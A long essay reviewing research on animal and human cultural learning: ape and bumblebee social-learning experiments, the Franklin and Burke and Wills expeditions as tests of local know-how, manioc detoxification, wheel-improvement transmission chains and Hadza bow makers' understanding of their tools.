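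To test whether a behaviour is in the zone, researchers give the materials to animals that have never seen it done. If one of them invents it, wild apes need not have copied it. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) cites examples including captive chimpanzees that invented nut cracking and algae scooping, and gorillas that invented a way of eating nettles. But an animal that could invent a technique may still have learned it from others. As van Leeuwen and colleagues observe, people copy many things they could easily work out alone.

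Failure to invent is also hard to interpret. In one experiment, wild chimpanzees from a community that did not crack nuts had access to stones, whole nuts and opened nuts for more than a year, and none learned to crack them. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts. Waiting longer can also change the result. The review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes chimpanzees that invented only part of a sequence when tested alone, although some in a group without a demonstrator eventually discovered all of it.

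The hypothesis also predicts that apes will fail to copy behaviours outside the zone. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees that had failed to make such tools by themselves in six hours still failed after humans showed them how. Four adults watching another species are weak evidence about chimpanzees in general, but the result fits Tennie and colleagues' prediction.

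### Learning what no animal had invented

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the prediction with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They used a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in the hole and push the drawer back, and the box then released a few peanuts. The researchers left a working box in each group's enclosure for three months, with about 75 balls around it. Both groups were interested enough to break off the lid in the first week and eat the peanuts inside, but no chimpanzee worked the drawer. The boxes stayed for another eight months without close monitoring, and nobody found a ball inside.

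The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, each group had 39 two-hour sessions in which the others could watch her, and 14 of the watching chimpanzees learned to work the box. All 14 had been within a metre and a half of a success at least nine times. A chimpanzee named Rachel learned after nine observations and then solved the task 926 times, while another, Renate, saw 406 successes and never learned it. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes were quicker to try the box, and quicker to solve it once they started.

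The primatologist Frans de Waal told Scientific American he hoped the debate over whether chimpanzees can learn new skills socially "is now over". The experiment does make it hard to argue that chimpanzees can learn only what they would have invented anyway. It is less clear what they copied, because an observer might have learned only that the balls and the drawer went together, then worked out the rest. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave this question to later studies. Thieves also stole most of the video from the first three months, so the evidence of how hard the chimpanzees tried depends partly on the researchers' observations.

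In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an insect. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab, which turned a lid and exposed sugar solution. No bee opened a box in the two colonies that had closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, or in a third that had them for 72 hours over 24 days. The researchers took about two days to train each demonstrator, and succeeded only after they put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Without that reward, 5 of 15 observer bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most 13.3 hours.

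All five successful observers had learned from bees that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five observers whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. Squeezing nearly merges the two steps into one, and a bee following close behind a squeezing demonstrator ended up making much the same movement. Bridges and colleagues therefore think that the bees reproduced the technique without imitating it. If so, an animal can learn a method fairly accurately from another without understanding what the other is trying to do.

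### Does a skill planted by people count?

Even Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria for cumulative culture require a repeated cycle of improvement. In both experiments, people supplied the invention and the animals passed it on once, with no evidence that they improved it. Bridges and colleagues did not test whether the skill would last as a tradition. In the wild it would probably die out, because bumblebee colonies in temperate regions last a year and only young queens survive.

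I would therefore not call either result accumulation, though both bear on the lifetime test in the stricter definition. The bee experiment comes closer to passing it, because bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, and every colony had the boxes for longer than that. Chimpanzees live for decades, so even eleven months is a small part of their lives.

Other experiments have tested whether chimpanzees improve on what they know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees first learned a laborious way of getting a token from a box and then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few changed their method while the old one still worked. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that could watch a skilled female switched, and most of those that switched later combined parts of what they had learned into a better technique.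 Chimpanzees can apparently combine techniques, but often do so only when they have a pressing reason to.

Homing pigeons come closer to the full cycle. When experimenters repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair with a newcomer, the routes became more efficient over the "generations". However, *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators even in the absence of sophisticated communication or thought* reproduced the improvement in simulated birds that followed very simple rules. The pigeons may meet the core criteria while falling well short of the lifetime test, since a single pigeon could in principle find the same route.

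### Chimpanzee toolsets and orangutan diets

Evidence from the wild comes from more natural conditions but usually lacks a record of how a behaviour developed. Bighorn sheep are a partial exception. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, sheep that people moved to new areas did not migrate at first. Over decades and generations, their spring migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grazing at higher altitudes.

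In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues used genes to reconstruct past contact between chimpanzee groups. Females usually leave their home group when they mature and can take techniques with them. The researchers compared DNA from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities with a map of 15 foraging behaviours, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*. Some behaviours needed no tool, some needed one, and the most complex needed a set of tools used in sequence. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick, then pull a plant stem through their teeth to make a brush-tipped probe and fish out the termites.

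Chimpanzee communities that shared toolsets tended to have genetic links from past migration, whereas the simplest behaviours showed no such pattern. This would be expected if chimpanzees rarely invent toolsets and mostly get them from other groups. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* also reports genetic evidence of past contact between sites where one had a toolset and the other had only its simpler components. This suggests that chimpanzees built the toolsets by adding to simpler techniques.

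Related groups may also live in similar forests or share inherited tendencies, so the correlation does not prove that migrants carried the techniques. Simple behaviours show no such pattern, which counts against this alternative but does not exclude it. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes a similar weakness in an earlier argument by Christophe Boesch, who inferred a cumulative history from differences between present-day groups. Gunasekaram and colleagues find only "a few instances" of cumulative culture and attribute the small number to limited contact between groups.

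A 2025 study of wild orangutans suggests that know-how can be too broad, as well as too complex, for one animal to discover alone. *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* used field observations to simulate how young orangutans learn what to eat. The simulated orangutans reliably developed diets as broad as an adult's only when they could learn from others in several ways. An orangutan might discover any one of these foods alone and still never find them all in time. This result depends on how well the simulation captures individual exploration.

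### Culture that does not run out

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other animals have cumulative culture and accurate transmission. They compare human culture with animal culture and with two other kinds of inheritance: epigenetic inheritance, which passes on changes in how genes work without changes in the DNA sequence, and the effect of parents on their offspring's development. They argue that all of these can accumulate changes, but that the process eventually stops in every case except human culture.

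Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) describes leafcutter ants as one example of animal culture. A young queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. Calling this "culture" stretches the word a long way, since the fungus may have changed without any ant learning anything. Humpback whale songs are a better example, because they spread between groups and grow more complex.

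Morgan suggests that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or goals within goals. Making breakfast means getting out the pots, measuring the ingredients, cooking and serving, and each of these has its own steps. People can extend such plans almost indefinitely, so there is nearly always something to add. But a chimpanzee that makes a brush-tipped probe before fishing for termites also completes a smaller goal on the way to a larger one, so the species would have to differ in how many levels of goals they can manage. Morgan's suggestion, if true, would also lend considerable support to the cognitive niche hypothesis, because this kind of planning is an ability of individuals.

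Andrea Migliano, who worked on the chimpanzee migration study, instead attributes the limit to chimpanzees' rigid hierarchies, restricted movement between groups and lack of spoken language. Like the collective brain hypothesis, this explains much of the difference by the network of learners. Her explanation and the earlier one could both be right, and no experiment has yet separated them.

It is hard to establish that cultural accumulation is open-ended, because no finite record can show that a process will never stop. A safer claim is that humans are the only species known to keep adding to its know-how across nearly every activity, to the point where one person could not invent even ordinary possessions from scratch. Copying may be necessary for human culture, but it cannot be what makes that culture unique, because some other animals can also learn what they failed to invent, and a few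 probably improve their traditions over generations.

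## The Franklin expedition and other lost explorers

Explorers have sometimes stranded themselves in unfamiliar countries and had to work out how to live there, a test no one would deliberately impose on healthy adults. Boyd and colleagues call these episodes "the lost European explorer experiment". The travellers are as intelligent as the local people and have every reason to try hard, yet they starve in places where the residents raise children. The best-known case is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America.

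### Two ships off King William Island

Franklin left England in May 1845 with two Royal Navy ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, food for three years and more than 1,000 books. The ships had steam engines and heating, and Franklin had already led two overland expeditions to the Arctic coast. After five men went home from Greenland, 129 remained. They spent the first winter at Beechey Island, where three died. In September 1846 the sea froze around both ships north-west of King William Island, and the next summer was too cold to free them. A party left a note on the island in May 1847 reporting "All well", but Franklin died that June. By April 1848 another 20 men had died. The remaining 105 left the ships and set off for the mainland, dragging boats on sledges, and all of them died.

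The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, through winters with average monthly temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. Boyd and colleagues describe some of the clothing this required. The Netsilik made winter clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Air inside the hairs made these skins warmer than seal or polar bear. A bell-shaped parka held in heat but let moisture out when the wearer threw back the hood. People wore five layers on their feet. Women sewed the waterproof seams with bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread.

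The Netsilik spent the winter on the sea ice, in domed snow houses about three metres high. People entered through a long tunnel below the level of the main room, which reduced heat loss. Skins lined the walls, so the room could warm to between 10 and 20 °C while the snow stayed near freezing. There was no firewood, so people cooked and melted ice over soapstone lamps that burned seal fat with a moss wick.

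The fat came from seals, which keep several breathing holes open as the ice thickens. A hunter broke the crust over a hole, sniffed to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler to plan the thrust. The hunter then covered most of the hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon's head came off in the seal with a line attached, and the hunter held the line until the seal tired. Hunters worked in teams to watch as many holes as possible.

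These techniques depended on one another. Hunters needed caribou clothing to stand for hours at a seal hole, and the lamps burned fat from the seals. A newcomer who worked out one technique could still have died for lack of another. Newcomers also had to start well before the need was urgent, because the clothing was made from caribou killed months earlier.

In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island with a crew of six and stayed for two winters. As Boyd and colleagues recount, Amundsen sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dogs. The whole crew survived both winters, and in 1906 the expedition completed the first voyage through the passage. Amundsen later used these skills in the race to the South Pole.

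John Rae, a surgeon with the Hudson's Bay Company, had shown much the same thing while Franklin's ships were still in the ice. He spent the winter of 1846–47 at Repulse Bay, several hundred kilometres to the south-east, with about a dozen men who lived largely by hunting and fishing. He learned from the Inuit how to build snow houses. In 1854 an Inuk told him that 35 to 40 white men had starved near the mouth of the Back River, which was the first reliable news of the expedition's fate.

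Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's sailors died because they lacked local knowledge, even though they had the same improvisational intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it.

### Too far from land, and probably ill

Many British crews survived Arctic winters without learning to live as the Inuit did. Park and Stenton, in *Too far from shore*, count six naval expeditions between 1819 and 1855 that used the same basic technology as Franklin's. Their death rate averaged 1.67 percent a year, compared with 1.38 percent for the whole navy in the 1830s. At these rates, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years.

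The navy had its own inherited method for Arctic winters. Ships carried enough food for the whole voyage, as well as lemon juice against scurvy. They spent the winter in a harbour, and hunting parties went ashore for fresh meat in autumn and spring. Franklin had orders to find a sheltered harbour, but in 1846 the ships froze in at least 20 kilometres from the nearest coast. For about 21 months the crews had little fresh food. Archaeologists have found only one of their campsites on the north-west coast of King William Island, where regular hunting trips would have left many.

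Park and Stenton think the crews ran short of thiamine (vitamin B1), which breaks down in stored food. The resulting disease, beriberi, starts with weak and painful legs. In the early twentieth century it was common among poor Newfoundland families who spent the winter eating mostly white flour, salt meat and salt fish. Most people who had it recovered when fresh food returned in summer. Beriberi would explain why few of Franklin's men died in the first two years and many in the third, and why at least 22 of them got less than 100 kilometres from the ships. But the evidence is indirect, because it consists of what the men ate and when they died.

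If this is right, the sailors had a method that usually worked, but it failed when they could not reach land. They did not die simply because they were Europeans in the Arctic. Local know-how would still have mattered, because there would have been ringed seals near the ships. The Netsilik hunted these seals at their breathing holes, which Park and Stenton judge was well beyond the sailors' abilities. This technique might have given the sailors enough fresh meat to stay healthy, but they did not work it out in two winters.

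Other researchers have blamed lead, perhaps from the solder in the food tins. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), in *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, used X-rays to map the lead inside crew members' bones. If the voyage had poisoned the crew, the men who lived longest should have absorbed the most lead, but the lead in the bones of men who died later, on King William Island, was similar to that in the bones of men who died earlier, on Beechey Island. Bones from a naval cemetery in Antigua contained up to 252 parts per million of lead, more than any from the expedition. Swanston and colleagues conclude that lead did not play a pivotal role. *A Re-Analysis of the Supposed Role of Lead* (2014), however, estimated the crew's range of exposure from seven skeletons and found that some men probably suffered little or no harm, while others may have suffered a good deal.

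Scurvy is harder to rule out. Swanston and colleagues cite a study that found no sign of it in the bones, but scurvy leaves a recognisable mark only if the sufferer starts to recover. Crews who later searched for Franklin did suffer from it. Tuberculosis is another possibility. Many of the survivors of 1848 were probably ill before they had any pressing reason to live off the land, so they were a poor test of what intelligent people can work out for themselves.

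The 105 men who came ashore from Franklin's ships were a large group to feed. Boyd and colleagues describe the Netsilik as living in small groups in a habitat unproductive even by Arctic standards. The sailors had guns and plenty of ammunition, but according to Park and Stenton there was little to shoot at that time of year. Even expert hunters might have gone hungry on that coast in a group that size. Boyd and colleagues point out that the name of King William Island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". But that harbour, where Amundsen stayed, is on the south-east coast, and Franklin's men landed in the north-west. Amundsen had seven people to feed, brought supplies and was in a better place, so what he learned from the Netsilik was only one of several advantages.

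Henrich gives a simpler explanation in an interview with the Canadian magazine Maclean's, *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*. He thinks the men died because Franklin considered the Inuit ignorant savages and would not consult them. However, Franklin died ten months before the crews left the ships, and some survivors did meet Inuit. *A Critical Assessment of the Oral Condition of the Crew* (Taichman, Gross and MacEachern, 2017) mentions several Inuit families who saw sailors dragging boats at Washington Bay, on the south-west coast. By then it was very late to start learning from the Inuit, and a few families could not have fed so many strangers for long.

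If Henrich is right about Franklin's attitude, the case is weaker evidence for one part of the argument. A crew that refused to ask for help may still have been able to learn, so its fate shows only the harm of not learning from others.

### Burke, Wills and a fern called nardoo

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke set out from Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the expedition was one of the most expensive in Australian history and took 27 camels and an oak table, but Burke had no experience of exploration. He left part of the expedition at a depot on Cooper Creek and went ahead with William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They took food for twelve weeks, as Henrich and McElreath recount in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, but were away for more than four months. Gray died on the way back. The other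 three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, about nine hours after the men there had given up and left.

They dug up a month's supplies and set off for a distant cattle station, but they never got there and were soon living beside the creek again. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men kept gathering nardoo, and it became their main food. It satisfied their hunger, but they grew steadily weaker. Wills wrote that starving on nardoo was "by no means unpleasant, but for the weakness one feels". Wills and Burke died within days of each other at the end of June.

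Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine, so the men may have had beriberi even when their stomachs were full. According to the blog *Dispatches from Fern Frontier* (2006), nutritionists found the disease's typical sequence of symptoms in the explorers' journals. King survived with permanent nerve damage in both legs, which is also consistent with beriberi. But the men had come back from the north exhausted and underfed, and Gray had died before nardoo became their staple. Beriberi probably hastened the deaths of men who were already starving.

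The Yandruwandha ate nardoo regularly, and accounts differ on how they avoided the disease. The National Museum of Australia credits careful preparation that removed the enzyme, and says Burke and Wills ate the plant raw. *Dispatches from Fern Frontier* instead implies that the explorers ground the spore cases, as the Yandruwandha did, but did not mix the flour with enough water. According to *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, the local method destroyed only some of the enzyme, and a varied diet made up the lost vitamins. *Bush Tucker*, on the expedition website The Dig Tree, adds that people had to eat nardoo with protein. The explorers copied the food, but they may have lacked the recipe, the rest of the diet or both.

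King went looking for the Yandruwandha after the other two died, and they took him in. When a rescue party arrived on 15 September, he had been living with them for more than two months. This is nearly a controlled comparison, because the same man on the same creek recovered once he had local food and company. But it does not show that how the nardoo was prepared made the difference. King later testified that the Yandruwandha "gave me plenty to eat", so he could have survived without learning much from them.

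The explorers were at least partly willing to learn from the Yandruwandha, although the museum describes the men as suspicious of them and sometimes hostile. *Bush Tucker* describes Wills visiting the Yandruwandha camp in May 1861, learning people's names and eating fish, nardoo and baked rats. On another visit he accepted an invitation to stay. The men could therefore have learned what they needed from willing people a short walk away, but they learned only some of it before their hosts moved on.

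Bad luck and poor leadership also contributed. Burke split the party twice, and the man responsible for bringing up the main supplies waited three months before leaving. The depot party later came back to check but missed the explorers' buried message because Burke's group had hidden all trace of their visit. If the depot party had waited one more day in April, Burke and Wills would probably have survived, even if they had learned nothing more about nardoo.

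### Castaways who coped

Henrich told Maclean's, "I've got a library of these things," referring to stories of lost explorers. Such a collection cannot show how often stranded people die, because writers choose these stories for their bad endings. Park and Stenton's figures help correct this bias because they include the naval crews who came home. But those crews had ships full of food and seldom had to live off the land.

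John Ross's crew spent four winters in the Arctic between 1829 and 1833, at first in Netsilik country near the Boothia Peninsula, and only three of them died. They got fresh food from the Netsilik and later used stores from an earlier shipwreck. Frederick Schwatka's party, which searched for traces of Franklin between 1878 and 1880, travelled more than 4,000 kilometres by sledge with Inuit companions and ate the same diet as the Inuit. Both cases support the view that help from local people makes a great difference.

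The experience of four Russian walrus hunters supports the cultural intelligence hypothesis less well. They were stranded in 1743 in Svalbard, which had no residents to ask. They had a gun with powder for about a dozen shots and a hut built by earlier hunters. When the powder ran out, they made spears and then a bow strung with bear sinew, and they lived mainly on reindeer. Three of the four were still alive when a ship found them in 1749. Alexander Selkirk, the sailor whose story helped inspire *Robinson Crusoe*, survived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704.

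These people improvised well, and a supporter of the cognitive niche could fairly cite them. But they also had a lot of inherited help. The Russians came from a coast where people had hunted in the Arctic for generations, so they already knew about cold, skins and scurvy. Selkirk ate goats that earlier sailors had brought to the island. Every castaway arrives with a culture, so these stories don't allow a direct comparison of intelligence with culture. They differ in how well the castaways' know-how suited the place where they ended up. Franklin's sailors knew how to survive in an icebound ship with a harbour and a hunting ground beside it, while the Russians knew how to survive on an Arctic shore.

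### Inventing and asking

Boyd and colleagues infer from the lost explorers that "intelligence alone is not enough". The cases support this modest claim, though less cleanly than the usual telling suggests, because illness, the size of the parties and bad decisions also contributed to the deaths. Their broader claim is that nobody is clever enough to acquire alone all the knowledge needed to live in any one habitat. This is plausible for the central Arctic, where so many techniques have to work together, but Selkirk survived alone on an easier island with a few tools and ordinary skills. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are better evidence for the broader claim. They were at home in the Arctic and remembered kayaks, but could not make them after an epidemic killed the people who knew how.

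Everyone in these stories was intelligent, so the stories cannot show how much intelligence matters. In two winters, Amundsen learned techniques that the Inuit had developed over many generations, and learning them took memory, planning and an understanding of what his teachers were trying to do. The comparison between Amundsen and Franklin mainly shows that asking people who already know is far quicker than inventing, which matters when a crew is hungry and has little time.

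The explorers' deaths also don't show whether the Inuit acquired their techniques mostly by reasoning, as Pinker would expect, or by copying what worked without knowing why. The Netsilik got enough thiamine from fresh meat, although nobody in the 1840s knew that it existed.

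## Whether people understand the techniques they inherit

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a staple food in much of the Amazon and Africa, but its roots can poison people who eat them unprepared. The root's cells store a cyanide compound separately from the enzyme that breaks it down. Crushing the cells brings the two together and releases hydrogen cyanide, which evaporates or washes away. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

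Much of the traditional processing of manioc looks unnecessary, because boiling the roots removes most of the bitterness and prevents the vomiting of acute poisoning. But boiling also destroys the enzyme that breaks down the cyanide compound, so some of the compound stays in the food. People who live on such food can develop goitre or konzo, a permanent weakness of the legs. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste, drops the slow steps and finds that the food tastes fine. Her reasoning is sensible, and the change saves her hours every day. If her family falls ill years later, she has little reason to suspect the manioc.

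On this account the technique is causally opaque, meaning that its users do not know why it works. But the mother is imaginary, and real processors know more than she does. The anthropologists Darna Dufour and Warren Wilson found that Tukanoans sort their manioc into two named kinds, one poisonous and one safe. The women may not know that small doses do slow harm, or how much of the poison each step removes, but there is little direct evidence about either. In Zaire, Hans Rosling and colleagues linked konzo to families who had shortened the soaking of their roots after a new road made quick sales profitable. This confirms that the slow steps matter, but not that the families were ignorant, since people who need money may knowingly take a risk. There is similar doubt about whether the Yandruwandha knew why their way of preparing nardoo worked.

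### A wheel that got faster

Experimenters can't watch a cooking method develop over centuries, so they use chains of people who each inherit a device from the person before. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi published the best-known of these experiments in 2019. Their device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke had a weight that could be set at any of 12 distances from the hub. French university students worked in chains of five, and each had five tries to make the wheel faster. Everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Participants earned more if they did well and if the next person did too.

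The wheel goes faster when its weights are close to the hub, because this lowers its moment of inertia and makes it easier to spin. Uneven weights can also help, because the wheel gets a better start when its top and downhill weights are farther out than the others. After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of moment of inertia, and the other five tested the effect of uneven weights.

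Across 14 chains of students, the average speed of the wheel on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the gain over four handovers was roughly 70 percent of the largest possible. Understanding of the wheel did not improve. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, when pure guessing would have given about 3.3.

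In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 received one that covered a single principle, 18 received an irrelevant one, and only 6 received one that covered both principles. People who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they never saw what an unbalanced one could do. They did better on questions about the principle they had inherited and worse on questions about the other. These effects cancelled out with two principles, but a partly correct explanation could do real harm to someone's understanding of a bow, which involves many more.

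The students put the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or on the useful side much more often than elsewhere, so they were not choosing at random. The first person in each chain, who had nobody to copy, reached about 80 percent of the maximum speed within five attempts. A device can evidently improve while its makers' understanding stays the same, but the vague understanding the students started with may explain much of the wheel's speed.

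### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud (2019) argue that individual minds play a much larger part in improving tools. They emphasise technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave and to apply what one learns to a new case, often without putting it into words. A learner who uses this ability to grasp how a tool works need not copy every detail, because they can reconstruct the rest.

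The wheel result contradicted this view, so the Lyon team looked for a flaw in the experiment and described what they found in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. For each pair of wheels, the test of understanding let students choose the first wheel, the second wheel, or "no difference", but "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that the correct answers would be spread evenly might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points regardless of what they knew about wheels.

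In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group who had never used the device. This time, they found that both understanding and speed rose along the chain.

The objection to the original test is fair, but it cannot fully account for the difference. Even if every generation had lost a third of its points to a bad option, scores would still have risen with knowledge, only less steeply. The new result also leaves the direction of cause uncertain. Someone who inherits two fast wheels can look for what they have in common, so understanding may be a result of good wheels as easily as a cause of them.

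*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment that used the same approach but gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Blind copying should do badly in these conditions. The wheels still improved, participants' understanding rose, and the solutions became more alike over the generations, as they would if people were working their way to the same good design.

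Learners can also converge because they share an expectation that overrides the evidence. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes an experiment by Tom Griffiths and collaborators in which people learned 50 pairs of numbers and then had to produce the second number of each pair from the first. Their answers became the training material for the next person. Some chains began with a curve and others with random points, but within about five people they had all arrived at a rising straight line, the pattern participants expected. In the wheel task, a shared expectation happened to be useful. Boyd and colleagues doubt that such expectations could explain the short, flat, backward-curving bow that Plains Indians used on horseback, since people have no innate inclination to make one.

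Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster over the generations. The speed of a person's wheels was unrelated to their score on the ten-pair test, but it was related to the quality of the theory they wrote. The theories, graded from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare drawings of them.

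This is a serious criticism of the 2019 result. But every Gothenburg participant after the first generation had inherited a written theory, and could score well by rewording it. The improvement in theories may therefore be another case of know-how that accumulates by copying. Högberg and colleagues are sceptical of all three experiments, including their own. The participants learned under very different conditions from a hunter who has handled bows since childhood. They were literate students who set the weights through a computer, and some were surprised to learn that there was a real wheel in front of them.

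### Improvement with nothing to understand

A better way to find out what reasoning contributes is to include a group for whom reasoning can't help. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this online with 900 people in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group moved four sliders that followed the same rules, without knowing that the sliders represented a wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among all 20,736 possible settings. People in this group could find a good setting by luck and pass it on, but they had no pattern to discover.

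Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups. The rise in the third shows that chance discoveries and copying are enough for some improvement. In the first experiment, people whose task had a real pattern earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those whose payoffs were random. Part of this advantage was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which one weight was heavier and the aim was to make the slowest wheel that would still get down the track. The advantage fell to about 4 pence. Since payoffs in each group rose by roughly 1 pence a generation, having a pattern to exploit was worth about four generations of copying.

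Even this probably overstates the value of understanding. When a task follows physical rules, settings close to a good one tend to be good too, so someone can make progress without any theory by changing one thing at a time and keeping what works. Shuffling the payoffs also prevented this kind of progress, so the 4 pence includes what simple tinkering would have earned.

The advantage also arose early, mostly in the first three generations of the second experiment. After that, people who tried to improve on a good setting often made it worse. A rough idea of what matters helps a beginner get close to a good setting, but it is not precise enough for the fine adjustments that remain. People who saw that the task involved a wheel began with more sensible settings, but those given unlabelled sliders did as well overall. This fits poorly with an account that gives a special role to reasoning about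 physical objects, as opposed to noticing patterns in general.

### What Hadza bow makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania provide a much better test than students with an unfamiliar wheel. More than 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and bow hunting provides most of the meat they eat. Boys begin making their own bows as young as three. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Boyd, compared what the hunters believed about bows with what engineers have measured. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) describes the work.

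Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. One question was whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the bow were harder to draw, and another was what would happen if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. Such changes involve trade-offs. For example, a string adjusted for speed may also vibrate more and make the bow worse overall.

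The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did no better than younger ones. There was no sign of a few experts whose knowledge the others might rely on, although the Hadza recognise some men as especially good at making arrows or finding honey.

The result for age is the most telling because it counts against the idea that practice gradually teaches a craftsman why the tool works. A man can evidently make good bows for fifty years without fully understanding their mechanics. But the interviews share a weakness with the wheel test. A bow maker may feel that a limb is too stiff and shave it correctly, yet be unable to answer a question about a change nobody makes. The study also concerns people who use an established design. Whoever first altered it may have understood more, since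 later users can keep an alteration after forgetting the reason for it.

The team also identified features of the bows and arrows that bowyers were more likely to understand. Harris does not take the result as proof that bowyers copy blindly, and wants a theory that accounts for both causal knowledge and inherited custom.

### Where the improvements come from

Natural selection needs no foresight, because mutations arise without regard to their usefulness and the better ones spread. If techniques improve in the same way, individual reasoning explains little of human success. A population of mediocre thinkers would still develop effective techniques as long as it was large, copied accurately and could tell who was doing well. If people instead reason their way to promising changes, human success depends on both culture and intelligence, because cleverer people would produce better changes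 for others to copy.

Pinker rejects the first picture. In *How the Mind Works* (1997) he argues that complicated cultural products come from people thinking hard about a problem, not from an accumulation of copying errors. This is certainly true of many inventions, and the Yanomamö hunters with their knotted vine did not have generations to wait. But Pinker's account does not require every user to be an inventor. One person in a thousand might see why a twist in the feathers steadies an arrow, and the rest could copy the arrow. The Hadza interviews would therefore look much the same whether the techniques came from insight or from accumulated copying errors.

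In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that children in foraging societies do more than watch and copy. They practise for years with real materials, in surroundings that adults have arranged, partly on purpose, to make learning easier. Breaking bows, for example, teaches an apprentice something about stress in wood. This account fits well with the Hadza children who make bows at three. It fits less well with the finding that knowledge did not increase with age, unless most of the learning is over by 15 or consists of a feel for the material that interviews would not detect.

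People can inherit explanations as well as techniques. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the invented example of a people who believe that hawk feathers suit arrows because hawks fly fast. Somebody then realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral on the shaft, and that twisted turkey feathers would do the same. Turkeys are easier to come by, so everyone gets better arrows. A society that had only copied successful arrows would have had no reason to try turkey feathers. However, the wheel experiment suggests that the explanations people pass on are often wrong, like the one about fast hawks.

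People can work out some techniques more easily than others. In the basket-making experiment reported in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people with no model to follow could plan and build a usable basket, and they improved it over several attempts. Most of what goes into a basket is visible in the finished product, whereas nobody could tell from a piece of manioc bread that the starch had stood for two days. Early human tools were probably more like baskets, so reasoning may have mattered most at the start, and copying more as techniques became harder to work out from the finished product.

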